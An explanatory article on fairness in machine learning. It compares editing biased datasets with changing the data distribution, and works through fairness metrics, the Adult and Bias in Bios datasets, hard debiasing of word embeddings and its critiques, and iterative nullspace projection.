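# Changing the data distribution or debiasing a dataset: two approaches to fairness in machine learning

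## Biased data and the two places to correct it

Machine learning systems find patterns in past examples and apply them to new cases. Employers use these systems to screen job applicants, lenders to score borrowers, and courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. If the past examples are biased against a group, a model trained on them tends to reproduce the bias. Researchers who study fairness in machine learning look for ways to measure and reduce this bias. Many of their methods change how the model is trained or adjust its outputs afterwards, while others correct the data instead.

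Bias can be corrected in a dataset or in the distribution the data come from. *Dataset-level debiasing* edits a fixed collection of records, texts or vectors to reduce its bias. An employer with a file of 200 past applicants might revise unfair ratings or delete gendered words from the CVs. A *distribution-level intervention* changes the probability distribution from which the data come, or specifies such a change. The same employer might advertise the job in different places, or replace an interview with a test of practical work, so that the next file is different before any editing. The distribution that an intervention is meant to produce is its *target distribution*.

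### How bias enters data

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, imagine two colleagues who each try to improve a model by collecting more data on women. The first has a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's, and it improves when she collects many more pictures of women. The second has a model that uses job candidates' records and ratings from human assessors, and it rarely predicts that a woman is suitable. He also collects more records of women, but the model's predictions don't change.

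The smile detector suffered from skewed sampling, which Suresh and Guttag call representation bias. Their real example is ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. About 45% of the pictures come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and classifiers trained on them are worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from Pakistan or India. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) also points out that a sensitive characteristic and a relevant one may be correlated in an unrepresentative sample when they aren't in the wider population.

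The hiring model had a different fault: its labels were assessors' ratings of the candidates, and the assessors rated women lower, so every new batch of ratings had the same bias. Arrest records are also biased as a measure of crime, because police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. Features can have a similar problem when they are less accurate for one group. For example, doctors miss a diagnosis more often in women when self-reported pain is a symptom, so the feature "diagnosed with the condition" indicates who has the condition less accurately for women than for men.

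Suresh and Guttag model dataset production as sampling followed by measurement. Collecting more data of the same kind changes only the sampling, which is why it helped the first engineer but not the second. They also describe a bias that remains even when sampling and measurement are perfect, because the data accurately record an unjust world. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* defines this historical bias as a variable's dependence on a sensitive characteristic when "in principle it should not" depend on it. Whether it should is a value judgement that cannot be computed from the dataset.

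### Two measures of unfairness

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a model picks some of them for interview. Each applicant has a *group label*, which is their recorded protected attribute (here sex), and a true label, which is positive if they are suitable.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable | 50 | 30 |
| Suitable and picked | 40 | 18 |
| Unsuitable and picked | 10 | 7 |
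| Share picked (positive rate) | 50% | 25% |
| Share of suitable applicants picked (true positive rate, TPR) | 80% | 60% |
| Share of unsuitable applicants picked (false positive rate, FPR) | 20% | 10% |

The *base rate* of a group is the share of its members whose true label is positive, which is 50% for the men and 30% for the women. *Demographic parity* holds when the model gives positive predictions to each group at the same rate. Here the rates differ by 25 percentage points. *Equal opportunity* holds when the groups have the same true positive rate (TPR), the share of people with a positive true label who receive a positive prediction. The difference between the groups' TPRs is the *TPR gap*, which is 20 percentage points here.

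One identity ties these numbers together:

positive rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

For the women it gives 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25. The two error rates describe how the model performs on suitable and unsuitable applicants, while the base rate describes who applied. Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) state more generally in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* that demographic parity and equal opportunity are functions of both the model and the data distribution. One can therefore reduce either gap by changing the model or the distribution.

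Sometimes better training cannot help. The *Bayes-optimal classifier* is the classifier with the lowest possible expected error, or expected cost, on a given distribution. It picks an applicant if the probability that they are suitable, given everything on record, reaches a threshold. If a wrongful pick costs *a* and a wrongful rejection costs *b*, the threshold is *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is 1/2 when the costs are equal. An employer who minds losing a good applicant three times as much as interviewing a poor one should therefore pick anyone with a probability of at least 1/4.

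Now suppose the records contained no useful information about women. Every woman would then have the same 30% probability of being suitable, and at a threshold of 1/2 the best possible classifier would reject all of them, so its true positive rate for women would be zero. The problem would be in the distribution, and a better algorithm could not remove it without losing accuracy. Sharma and colleagues call a distribution *ideal* when the best classifier on it is exactly fair however its errors are weighted.

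### A sample and its source

A dataset is a finite sample from a distribution, which gives the probability that a record will have any particular combination of features, group and label. The employer's advertising, reputation and assessment methods produce the distribution that the 200 applicants came from, and another 200 from the same distribution would give a somewhat different table.

It is easy to underestimate how much fairness measurements vary from sample to sample. In the hiring table, the women's true positive rate (TPR) of 60% is based on 30 people. By the usual approximation, a 95% confidence interval for the TPR gap runs from about zero to 41 points, so the sample barely establishes that a gap exists. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, repeatedly drew 1,000 records from standard datasets and found that measured fairness varied widely when they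 retrained the model on each draw. It varied even when they kept one model fixed and changed only the test records. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) describes two errors that result from treating such figures as exact: mistaking a random fluctuation for bias, and overlooking small but real disparities in large groups.

A larger sample shrinks this noise. It leaves a gap that belongs to the distribution where it was.

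### Editing rows and changing where they come from

In the employer example, an audit might find that assessors wrongly marked 20 of the women as unsuitable. Correcting those 20 labels is a dataset-level edit, since no new person has applied and no feature has changed. If the 20 include the seven "unsuitable" women whom the model picked, the dataset now has 50 suitable women, of whom the model picked 25. The women's measured true positive rate drops from 60% to 50%, even though the model's decisions haven't changed. Any benefit from the edit comes when the employer trains a new model on the corrected labels.

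The employer could also change the source in two ways. It could recruit through channels that reach more qualified women, raising their base rate to 50%. Or it could replace an assessment that works badly for women with one that has the same error rates for women as for men. The table below shows how each change affects the women's figures. The picking rule stays the same throughout, as do the men's positive rate of 50% and TPR of 80%.

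| Change | Women's base rate | Women's TPR | Women's FPR | Women's positive rate | Parity gap (points) | TPR gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 60% | 10% | 25% | 25 | 20 |
| 20 labels corrected | 50% | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25 | 30 |
| New recruitment | 50% | 60% | 10% | 35% | 15 | 20 |
| New assessment | 30% | 80% | 20% | 38% | 12 | 0 |
| New recruitment and assessment | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

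Recruitment narrows the parity gap but doesn't change the TPR gap. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove this in general, provided that suitable women's CVs look the same as before, and likewise for every other combination of group and label. A shift in base rates then leaves a fixed model's error rates unchanged, while its positive rates change according to the identity above. They also prove that an informative model that satisfies demographic parity at one set of base rates will violate it at another, unless the groups' base rates change in one particular proportion. The parity in the last row of the table, for example, would be lost if the women's base rate fell back to 30%. Real recruitment drives may break the condition that CVs look the same, since applicants from a new source can have different-looking ones.

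The new assessment closes the TPR gap, but the table also shows that the employer now interviews 20% of unsuitable women, up from 10%.

Correcting labels matters for testing as well as for training. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used a dataset of 856 school students with two sets of labels, one recording people's guesses about how each student would do and the other recording how the students did. They trained models on the guesses, using various fairness methods. Fairer models were less accurate when tested against guesses, which is the trade-off that fairness research usually reports, but more accurate when tested against the real outcomes. The dataset is small, and real outcomes can also be biased, but the reversal is a good reason to distrust accuracy measured against labels from the same biased source as the training labels.

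Correcting the file fixes only this year's data. The assessors who misjudged 20 women will also rate next year's applicants, and somebody will have to find and correct their new errors. Changing the assessment avoids this repeated work, but it takes time and money and requires control over how the data arise, which a researcher who downloads a public dataset doesn't have.

### The scope of the two terms

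Some dataset-level methods edit numerical representations of the data rather than readable rows. Many language systems, for example, store each word or text as an *embedding*, a list of numbers learned from how people use language. *Concept erasure* alters representations so that a stated class of predictors can no longer predict a given attribute, such as gender, from them. An edit that stops every simple predictor may still leave information that a more complex one can use.

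"Distribution-level" has no standard definition. *Debiasing Methods for Fairer Neural Models in Vision and Language Research* (2022), a survey, has a "distributional" category that includes both changing the data distribution and editing individual items in a dataset. Defrance and colleagues describe all correction before training as modifying the training distribution, and *Where to Intervene?* (2026) uses nearly the same words. This broad usage is right in one sense, because any edit to a file changes its proportions. The term is more informative when limited to methods that concern the source of the data, including records that nobody has collected yet. In this narrower sense, it covers three kinds of work.

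Changing how data is collected can mean changing whom an organisation samples, what it measures, or the social conditions that shape both. In *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), Li, Raymond and Bergman built a résumé-screening algorithm that gives extra credit to candidates about whom the firm knows little, so that it learns how good candidates from under-represented groups are. Using recruitment data from a Fortune 500 firm, they report that the algorithm selected candidates with higher eventual hiring rates, and a more diverse group, than the firm's existing practice did. Conventional screening algorithms also improved hiring rates, but not diversity. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) studies "societal interventions", which change the conditions that produce people's features while the classifier stays fixed.

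**Generating data from an altered model.** A program learns the distribution of the real data, then generates artificial records under a fairness requirement. *Fairness GAN* (2018) trains a neural network to generate features and outcomes that stay close to the real ones within each group, while the outcomes meet demographic parity or equal opportunity.

One method computes a target distribution for the data, usually the nearest one with some fairness property, and then a map that moves records towards it. Sharma and colleagues, for example, look for the nearest ideal distribution.

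"Nearest" needs a measure of distance. *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q, and is zero when they are the same:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

Moving the women's base rate from 30% (Q) to 50% (P) gives a KL divergence of 0.5 log(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.7), or about 0.087 with natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.082, so the direction of comparison matters. KL divergence does not account for how far apart the values are, and it is infinite if a value has positive probability under P but zero probability under Q.

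*Optimal transport* does take those distances into account. It turns one distribution into another by moving its mass the shortest average distance. If three women score 4, 5 and 6 on a test and three men score 6, 7 and 8, one optimal plan raises each woman's score by two points. The plan pairs each old score with a new one, and a method can use such pairs to derive a rule for later applicants. *Off-sample repair* means applying a correction to records that were not available when the correction was designed.

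Reweighting has features of both approaches. It works on a fixed file, leaving every record as it is and changing how much each one counts in training. But the weights imitate a sample from a different distribution, such as one in which suitable women are more common. Reweighting cannot represent a kind of applicant who never appears in the file, a weakness that *Fair Densities via Boosting the Sufficient Statistics of Exponential Families* (2020) finds in many relabelling and reweighting methods.

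Research has focused overwhelmingly on existing data. *Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness* (Deck, Zipperling and colleagues, 2026) reviews 79 papers, 41 of them primary studies and the rest surveys. It sorts the primary studies by whether a method refines existing data or extends them with newly collected data. Thirty-five studies refine existing data, six extend them, and none does both. Five of the six concern collecting more records. The sixth discusses new features and labels but offers no working procedure for acquiring them.

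Deck and colleagues' division differs from the one between dataset and distribution. They count synthetic data as refinement because it rearranges information already in the dataset, so *Fairness GAN* is among their 35. The review also depends on its search terms, and they acknowledge that it may have missed related work on data quality and governance. They did not compare how well the methods work. Still, 35 to six is a wide margin, and they plausibly explain it by saying that collecting data costs more and its benefits are hard to predict. They say that the sources of unfairness should also be tackled further upstream, for example by changing recruitment policies instead of only resampling the training data.

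### Adult and Bias in Bios

Adult is one of two datasets that recur in experiments on both approaches. It holds 48,842 records from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey, each with 14 attributes, including age, sex and race. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated the dataset to a public repository in 1996. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues found more than 300 fairness papers that use Adult.

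Adult is popular more because it is convenient than because it is realistic. Few institutions need to guess whether someone earns more than $50,000, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* calls the task contrived and notes that people tend to under-report income in household surveys. Ding and colleagues show that $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994, but at the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A model can therefore be right about most women by predicting a low income, and a standard model reached 92.7% accuracy on women against 85% overall. When Ding and colleagues moved the threshold, the size of the fairness gaps and the accuracy lost in closing them both changed, so a result on Adult alone is weak evidence of how a method will perform elsewhere.

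They also rebuilt the dataset from census sources and compared it with a larger one from 2018. The same type of model had a TPR gap between white and Black people of 11.5 points on 49,531 records from 1994 and 14.8 points on about 1.6 million records from 2018. The larger dataset did not narrow the gap because the newer data came from a society that was still unequal. A model that met demographic parity in one US state could also fail it in another.

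*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) contains 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers. De-Arteaga and colleagues collected them by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. The task is to predict the occupation from the biography without its first sentence. The researchers inferred each person's gender from the pronouns, which allows for only two genders, and they note that people with online biographies differ from the workforce at large.

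Each of the 28 occupations has its own TPR gap. For surgeons, it is the share of female surgeons whom the model correctly classifies as surgeons, minus the same share for men. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the correlation between an occupation's gap and its percentage of women was between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three types of model they tried. They prove that such a pattern makes an existing imbalance worse. Suppose an occupation has 200 women and 800 men, and a model correctly classifies 60% of the women and 80% of the men. It identifies 120 women and 640 men, so a recruiter who relies on it will see a pool that is about 16% female, although the occupation is 20% female.

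## Removing a gender direction from word embeddings

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, proposed hard debiasing, the best-known method for editing gender bias out of embeddings. It works on static embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of context. In the 2010s these lists were a standard input to language software, including programs that rank web pages and read CVs. Newer language models compute a new list for each word in its context, so hard debiasing is now mostly of historical interest. But Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings*, point out that static embeddings need less computing power and that many language tasks still use them.

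Hard debiasing is a dataset-level edit in which the dataset is a table of vectors. The texts behind the vectors stay as they were.

### Finding the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues worked mainly with a word2vec embedding of Google News articles, which represents each of 3 million words and phrases as a vector of 300 numbers. For most experiments they kept only 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases. Each vector is an arrow in a 300-dimensional space, and words that occur in similar contexts have arrows that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Bolukbasi and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1, so the cosine equals the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates.

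Differences between word vectors also carry meaning. Subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Starting from "computer programmer" instead of "king" gives a vector close to "homemaker".

The difference between the vectors for "she" and "he" is a rough gender direction, but a single pair is unreliable because words can have several senses ("man" is a verb in "man the station"). Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took the differences for ten pairs, including she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John, and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences varied most. This single direction accounted for most of the variation, and they used it as the gender direction, *g*, a vector of length 1.

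The dot product *w · g* then measures how far a word *w* leans towards one gender. Its average size over 327 occupations was only 0.08, but the occupations fell in a recognisable order, with "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" at the female end of the she–he line and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the male end. Positions on this line had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was. The pattern also appeared outside Google News, as the positions had a correlation of 0.81 with those in GloVe, an embedding that uses a different algorithm and, in this case, text from the wider web.

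### Neutralising and equalising

Hard debiasing treats words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen" and "father", differently from other words. Bolukbasi and colleagues used a dictionary to help pick out 218 of these gendered words, then trained a classifier to find more, bringing the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million entries. They treated all other words as neutral, but acknowledged that the choice is partly subjective.

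The *neutralise* step removes the gender component of each neutral word and scales the vector back to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

The *equalise* step then adjusts gendered pairs so that every neutral word is equally close to both members. For a pair with midpoint μ, it first removes the midpoint's gender component, which gives ν = μ − (μ · g) g. The two words become

she′ = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g  and  he′ = ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

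A made-up example in two dimensions shows why both steps are necessary. The first coordinate represents gender, with "she" on the positive side, and the second represents all other meaning, so the gender direction is g = (1, 0).

| | nurse | she | he | Cosine of nurse and she | Cosine of nurse and he |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| After neutralising | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
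| After equalising | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.70) | (−0.71, 0.70) | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Neutralising "nurse" leaves it closer to "he" than to "she", because the two pronouns also differ in the second coordinate. Equalising replaces their second coordinates, 0.6 and 0.8, with the average of 0.7 and sets their first coordinates at equal distances on either side of zero. In two dimensions every neutral word would end up at (0, 1) or (0, −1), but a real embedding has 299 dimensions besides the gender direction in which "nurse" and "surgeon" can still differ.

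Equalising removes useful differences between words. For example, one can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" it, and a language program should reflect that difference. Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried a softer version, which balances removing gender against keeping all the original similarities between words, but it was less effective at reducing bias.

### The analogy test

To test the result, Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote a program that finds pairs of words related in the same way as "she" and "he". It scores each pair by how nearly parallel the difference between its two word vectors is to she − he, and ignores pairs whose words are too far apart in meaning. Ten crowd workers in the United States judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least half of the workers called 29 (19%) stereotypes, such as "nurse" and "surgeon" or "sewing" and "carpentry". After hard debiasing, the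 figure was 6%. The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to…" with "nurse", and the edited one with "physician".

The edit did little harm to the embedding's general quality. The edited embedding produced about as many appropriate analogies as before, such as "queen" and "king". Its scores on two standard word-similarity tests moved from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and its score on a standard analogy test stayed at 57.0.

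However, analogies are weak evidence about bias. In the usual procedure, a program may not answer with a word from the question, so "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor" is impossible even if "doctor" is neutral. The generator used by Bolukbasi and colleagues also has to pair two different words. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) argue that the way researchers used analogies exaggerated some biases and perhaps hid others, although they agree that embeddings contain human biases. The analogy test also looks for word pairs along the she–he direction, which is almost exactly what the edit removes from neutral words, so a good score shows little more than that the edit ran correctly.

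### What survives the edit

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) asked whether debiased embeddings still reveal which supposedly neutral words had been "male" or "female" before debiasing. They examined the published hard-debiased vectors and GN-GloVe, an embedding that is debiased during training.

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, had designed GN-GloVe partly because hard debiasing depends on a correct list of neutral words, and partly because fields such as medicine need information about gender. Standard GloVe learns vectors from counts of how often words occur near one another. Zhao and colleagues added two terms to the quantity that training minimises:

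J = J(GloVe) + 0.8 J(separate) + 0.8 J(neutral)

The "separate" term pushes male words such as "waiter" away from female words such as "waitress" in the last coordinate of each vector. The "neutral" term penalises neutral words for any gender component in the other coordinates. A user who wants neutral vectors can drop the last coordinate. By Zhao and colleagues' measure, the average gender projection of occupation words was 0.080 in GloVe and 0.052 in GN-GloVe. Hard debiasing of the same GloVe vectors reduced the average to 0.019.

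Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most "male" and 500 most "female" neutral words, as measured in the original embedding. They used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the edited vectors into two clusters without any information about gender. They then took the 5,000 most biased words, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them to predict the original leaning, and tested it on the other 4,000. Random guessing would be right half the time in both tests. They also counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, and correlated this count with the word's original bias.

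| | Before hard debiasing | After hard debiasing | Standard GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original gender leaning | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on unseen words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation of bias with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation of bias with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

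Every figure fell only slightly. After the edit, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg explain that a word's similarity to most other words hardly depends on the gender direction. If two words have a cosine of 0.50 and each has a gender component of 0.08, the average size for occupations in Google News, neutralising them reduces their cosine to (0.50 − 0.08²) / (1 − 0.08²), or about 0.497. Even if each had a component of 0.30, the cosine would drop only to 0.45.

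Bolukbasi and colleagues knew of this problem, which they called indirect bias, and the edit does weaken some associations. They calculated that the gender direction accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". After the edit, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations closest to the softball end of a softball–football line, though "bookkeeper" still was.

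The high accuracies need careful interpretation, because Gonen and Goldberg chose the most strongly gendered words. The male ones included "teammates", "training camp" and "knee surgery", and the female ones "bra", "diets" and "breastfeeding". An algorithm that only separated sport from clothing and motherhood would match the original leanings quite well, so part of what survives is ordinary subject matter. But a program that screens CVs can use subject matter to favour men as easily as it can use stereotypes. If past decisions favoured applicants whose CVs contained typically male words, the program can learn that preference even if the CVs contain no pronouns.

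A theoretical result helps explain why the edit falls short. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, found that under certain conditions, removing a bias direction is equivalent to training the embedding on an unbiased corpus. However, that corpus is unbiased only with respect to the words that define the direction, such as "he" and "she". It could still use "nurse" and "receptionist" in the same kinds of sentence, so the edit is not as good as changing the data at its source. Removing one direction defeats a predictor that uses only that direction, whereas later concept-erasure methods such as LEACE aim to defeat every linear classifier.

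### Association tests

Gonen and Goldberg also ran the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017. It adapts a psychological test of people's implicit associations. The user supplies two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. In one standard version these are male names, female names, career words and family words. Each target word *w* gets a score:

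s(w, A, B) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B)

The effect size is the difference between the two sets of targets, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words:

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s

Suppose the male names have an average cosine of 0.30 with career words and 0.20 with family words, and the female names have the reverse. The average scores are then 0.10 and −0.10, a difference of 0.20. If the standard deviation is 0.12, d is 0.20/0.12, or about 1.7. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. The p-value is the fraction of many random shuffles of the target words between X and Y that give a larger difference than the real one.

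In the hard-debiased embedding, male and female names still differed significantly in their association with career versus family (p = 0 to the precision reported), mathematics versus the arts (p = 0.00016), and science versus the arts (p = 0.047). All three differences were also significant in GN-GloVe.

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, and that someone can make almost any word look gendered relative to another by deliberately choosing the attribute sets. WEAT also relies on cosines, which measure similarity fairly only if the vectors spread out about equally in all directions, but in many embeddings they bunch together. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) corrected for this in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* by *whitening* the embeddings, which shifts and rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. Across ten standard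 tests on seven models, whitening changed 22 of the 70 results from significant to non-significant or the reverse.

Two of the static results that disappeared were word2vec's links between male and female terms and mathematics versus the arts, and between those terms and science versus the arts. The link between names and careers remained, with d falling from 1.89 to 1.81 in word2vec and from 1.72 to 1.63 in GloVe. It isn't clear that the whitened scores are the right ones for word2vec, because whitening slightly lowered its agreement with human judgements on two of three similarity benchmarks. Whitening improved GloVe's agreement on all three. The findings from clusters and classifiers don't depend on WEAT, so they are the stronger part of Gonen and Goldberg's case.

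### Whether the edit helps in use

Changing the geometry of word embeddings affects people only if it changes what a system does. Zhao and colleagues tested this with coreference resolution, which here means working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous", the pronoun refers to the CEO. The test compared stereotyped sentences like this one with copies that swap the pronoun's gender. A system with ordinary GloVe vectors scored 76.2 on the stereotyped sentences and 46.0 on the others (the scores combine precision and recall, out of 100), a gap of 30.2 points. Hard debiasing cut the gap to 15.7. GN-GloVe cut it to 20.5, or to 16.1 without the gender coordinate. On ordinary text, all the systems scored between 65.9 and 66.5.

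Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, got the opposite result on a different task, and one of them had led the work on hard debiasing. They used the Bias in Bios dataset. A neural network read each biography as a sequence of GloVe vectors, which stayed fixed during training, and predicted the occupation. Prost and colleagues compared four inputs:

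- ordinary GloVe vectors
- the same vectors, after deleting explicit gender words such as pronouns from the text
- hard-debiased vectors
- "strongly debiased" vectors, for which they neutralised every word in the vocabulary, including "he" and "she"

In the strongly debiased version, both words in each equalised pair have the same vector, so the network receives the same input for "he" and "she". After training, Prost and colleagues also tried to predict the person's gender from the network's internal summary of each biography. Always guessing the more common gender would be right about 54% of the time.

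| Input | Occupation accuracy | Average TPR gap | Gender recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GloVe | 81.8% | 9.1 points | 86% |
| Gender words deleted | 80.4% | 7.0 points | 68% |
| Hard-debiased | 80.7% | 11.9 points | 88% |
| Strongly debiased | 81.7% | 6.9 points | 66% |

Hard debiasing widened the TPR gap by about 30%. Prost and colleagues suggest that it made gender easier to detect. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, but in ordinary GloVe each of them has some gender component, much of it unrelated to the person described. Averaged over a whole biography, these components obscure the few words that do reveal gender. Hard debiasing removes the gender component from neutral words but keeps it in "he" and "she", so what remains reflects the person's gender more clearly. Prost and colleagues found that the gender-specific words alone clearly separated men's biographies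 from women's, while all the words together did not.

Prost and colleagues also tried the two steps of strong debiasing separately. Projecting every word away from the gender direction gave a TPR gap of 10.3 points, which is worse than no edit. Merging the gendered pairs gave 8.0, and both steps together gave 6.9. Most of the benefit therefore came from hiding the difference between "he" and "she". Deleting those words from the text worked nearly as well but reduced accuracy more. They report a single figure for each input, with no range across repeated training runs, so the difference between 6.9 and 7.0 is not meaningful. The rise from 9.1 to 11.9 is harder to dismiss because the gender-recovery figures and the word-level measurements are consistent with it.

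The coreference and biography results are compatible. The coreference system has to link a pronoun to an occupation, and hard debiasing directly weakens the association between the two. The biography classifier can learn from its own training data that surgeons are usually men, so it only needs the embedding to reliably indicate who is a man.

### Bias in embeddings and bias in applications

In a broader study, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether a lower bias score in an embedding means less bias in the systems that use it. They trained hundreds of models for English coreference and for hate-speech detection in English and Spanish. They used two kinds of static embedding, word2vec and fastText. FastText builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling.

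For each embedding, they used two methods to produce versions with less bias and versions with more. One method removed up to 5% of the training text, either sentences that fit a stereotype ("She was a talented housekeeper") to reduce bias, or sentences that went against one to increase it. The other adjusted the trained vectors, moving chosen pairs of words closer together and others farther apart. For every version, they recorded the WEAT effect size and the difference in the application's precision or recall between groups, then calculated the correlation between the two.

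They found no correlation that held across tasks, languages and embeddings. The clearest positive correlation was in coreference with word2vec, where it was moderate for both precision and recall. One would most expect a correlation there, since the coreference sentences and the WEAT lists both rely on common career words. Coreference with fastText showed no significant correlation. In English hate-speech detection, the correlation with recall was moderately positive for edits to the vectors and moderately negative for edits to the text. For gender in Spanish, no condition showed a positive correlation.

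Switching between unmodified embeddings could also reverse an application's bias. With fastText, the English hate-speech detector's precision was 10 points higher for abuse aimed at men than for abuse aimed at women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left out hard debiasing because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that it leaves a word's neighbours in place. They checked that both of their own methods moved words relative to one another, so superficial changes to the embeddings can't explain the missing correlation between WEAT scores and bias in applications. Poor measurement may partly explain it, since WEAT has flaws. For instance, the existing Spanish word lists were literal translations in which the nouns for both science and the arts were nearly all grammatically feminine, and the researchers had to rewrite them. Either way, they advise developers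 to measure bias in the application itself.

Research on language models has not settled whether bias inside a model carries over to the tasks it is used for. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) argues that earlier studies may have missed a connection because they measured bias in the model and bias in the task differently, and finds that bias does carry over when the measures match. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) reduced gender stereotypes inside three language models and found fairer predictions in most settings, on datasets that included Adult. But *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Arzaghi and colleagues changed the models and measured the outcome, which is better evidence about the effect of an edit than a correlation between scores. However,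 their method retrains the model to balance its answers about men and women, so its success is weak evidence about the effect of removing a direction from a table of word vectors.

### Recent work on static embeddings

Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, tested whether the original method would work better if it removed more directions from GloVe, word2vec and fastText embeddings. The leading direction explained about 48% of the variation among gendered pairs, the first five nearly 80% and the first ten more than 93%. Removing the leading direction brought direct bias almost to zero, which is nearly guaranteed because direct bias is a word's projection on a gender direction. WEAT scores fell more slowly and sometimes rose again as more directions were removed. The vectors also moved steadily further from their original positions, and words tended to lose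 more of their original neighbours. Removing more directions thus damaged the embedding without reliably removing the associations that Gonen and Goldberg had found.

Others have tried to limit the damage. *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding* (Sugino and Itoh, 2025) lets the user choose what fraction of the gender component to remove from a Japanese embedding, because the effect of removal differed greatly between categories of words. Kocadag and colleagues extended the approach to combinations of gender and race. They represented each combination by adding two word vectors or joining them end to end, then weakened the directions for warmth and competence, two dimensions from social psychology along which people tend to stereotype groups. The edited vectors largely kept their meaning, as measured by the stability of similarity rankings and performance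 on analogies, and removing only part of each component disturbed them least. These measures do not show whether a system using the vectors would treat people more fairly.

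## Removing gender from a language model's internal representations

Hard debiasing can edit a table of static embeddings once and save the result. Language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2 compute new vectors, called hidden states or representations, for every text in a series of layers, so they have no table of finished vectors to edit. To predict a person's occupation from a biography, a program might feed one vector from the last layer (768 numbers in the standard version of BERT) to a simple classifier.

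A language model computes its vectors separately for each text, so removing gender from them requires a rule that works on any vector the model might produce. Researchers fit this rule on vectors from a sample of texts with known gender labels, then apply it to vectors from other texts.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which learns gender directions from data instead of taking them from hand-picked pairs such as she–he. It repeats three steps:

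1. Train a linear classifier, with a weight vector *w*, to predict gender from the vectors.
2. Remove each vector's component along *w*, which gives x′ = x − (w · x) w / ‖w‖². The classifier is now useless, because w · x′ is zero for every text.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors, and continue until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common gender.

The vectors are then *linearly guarded* against gender. One round is rarely enough, because many directions each carry part of the signal.

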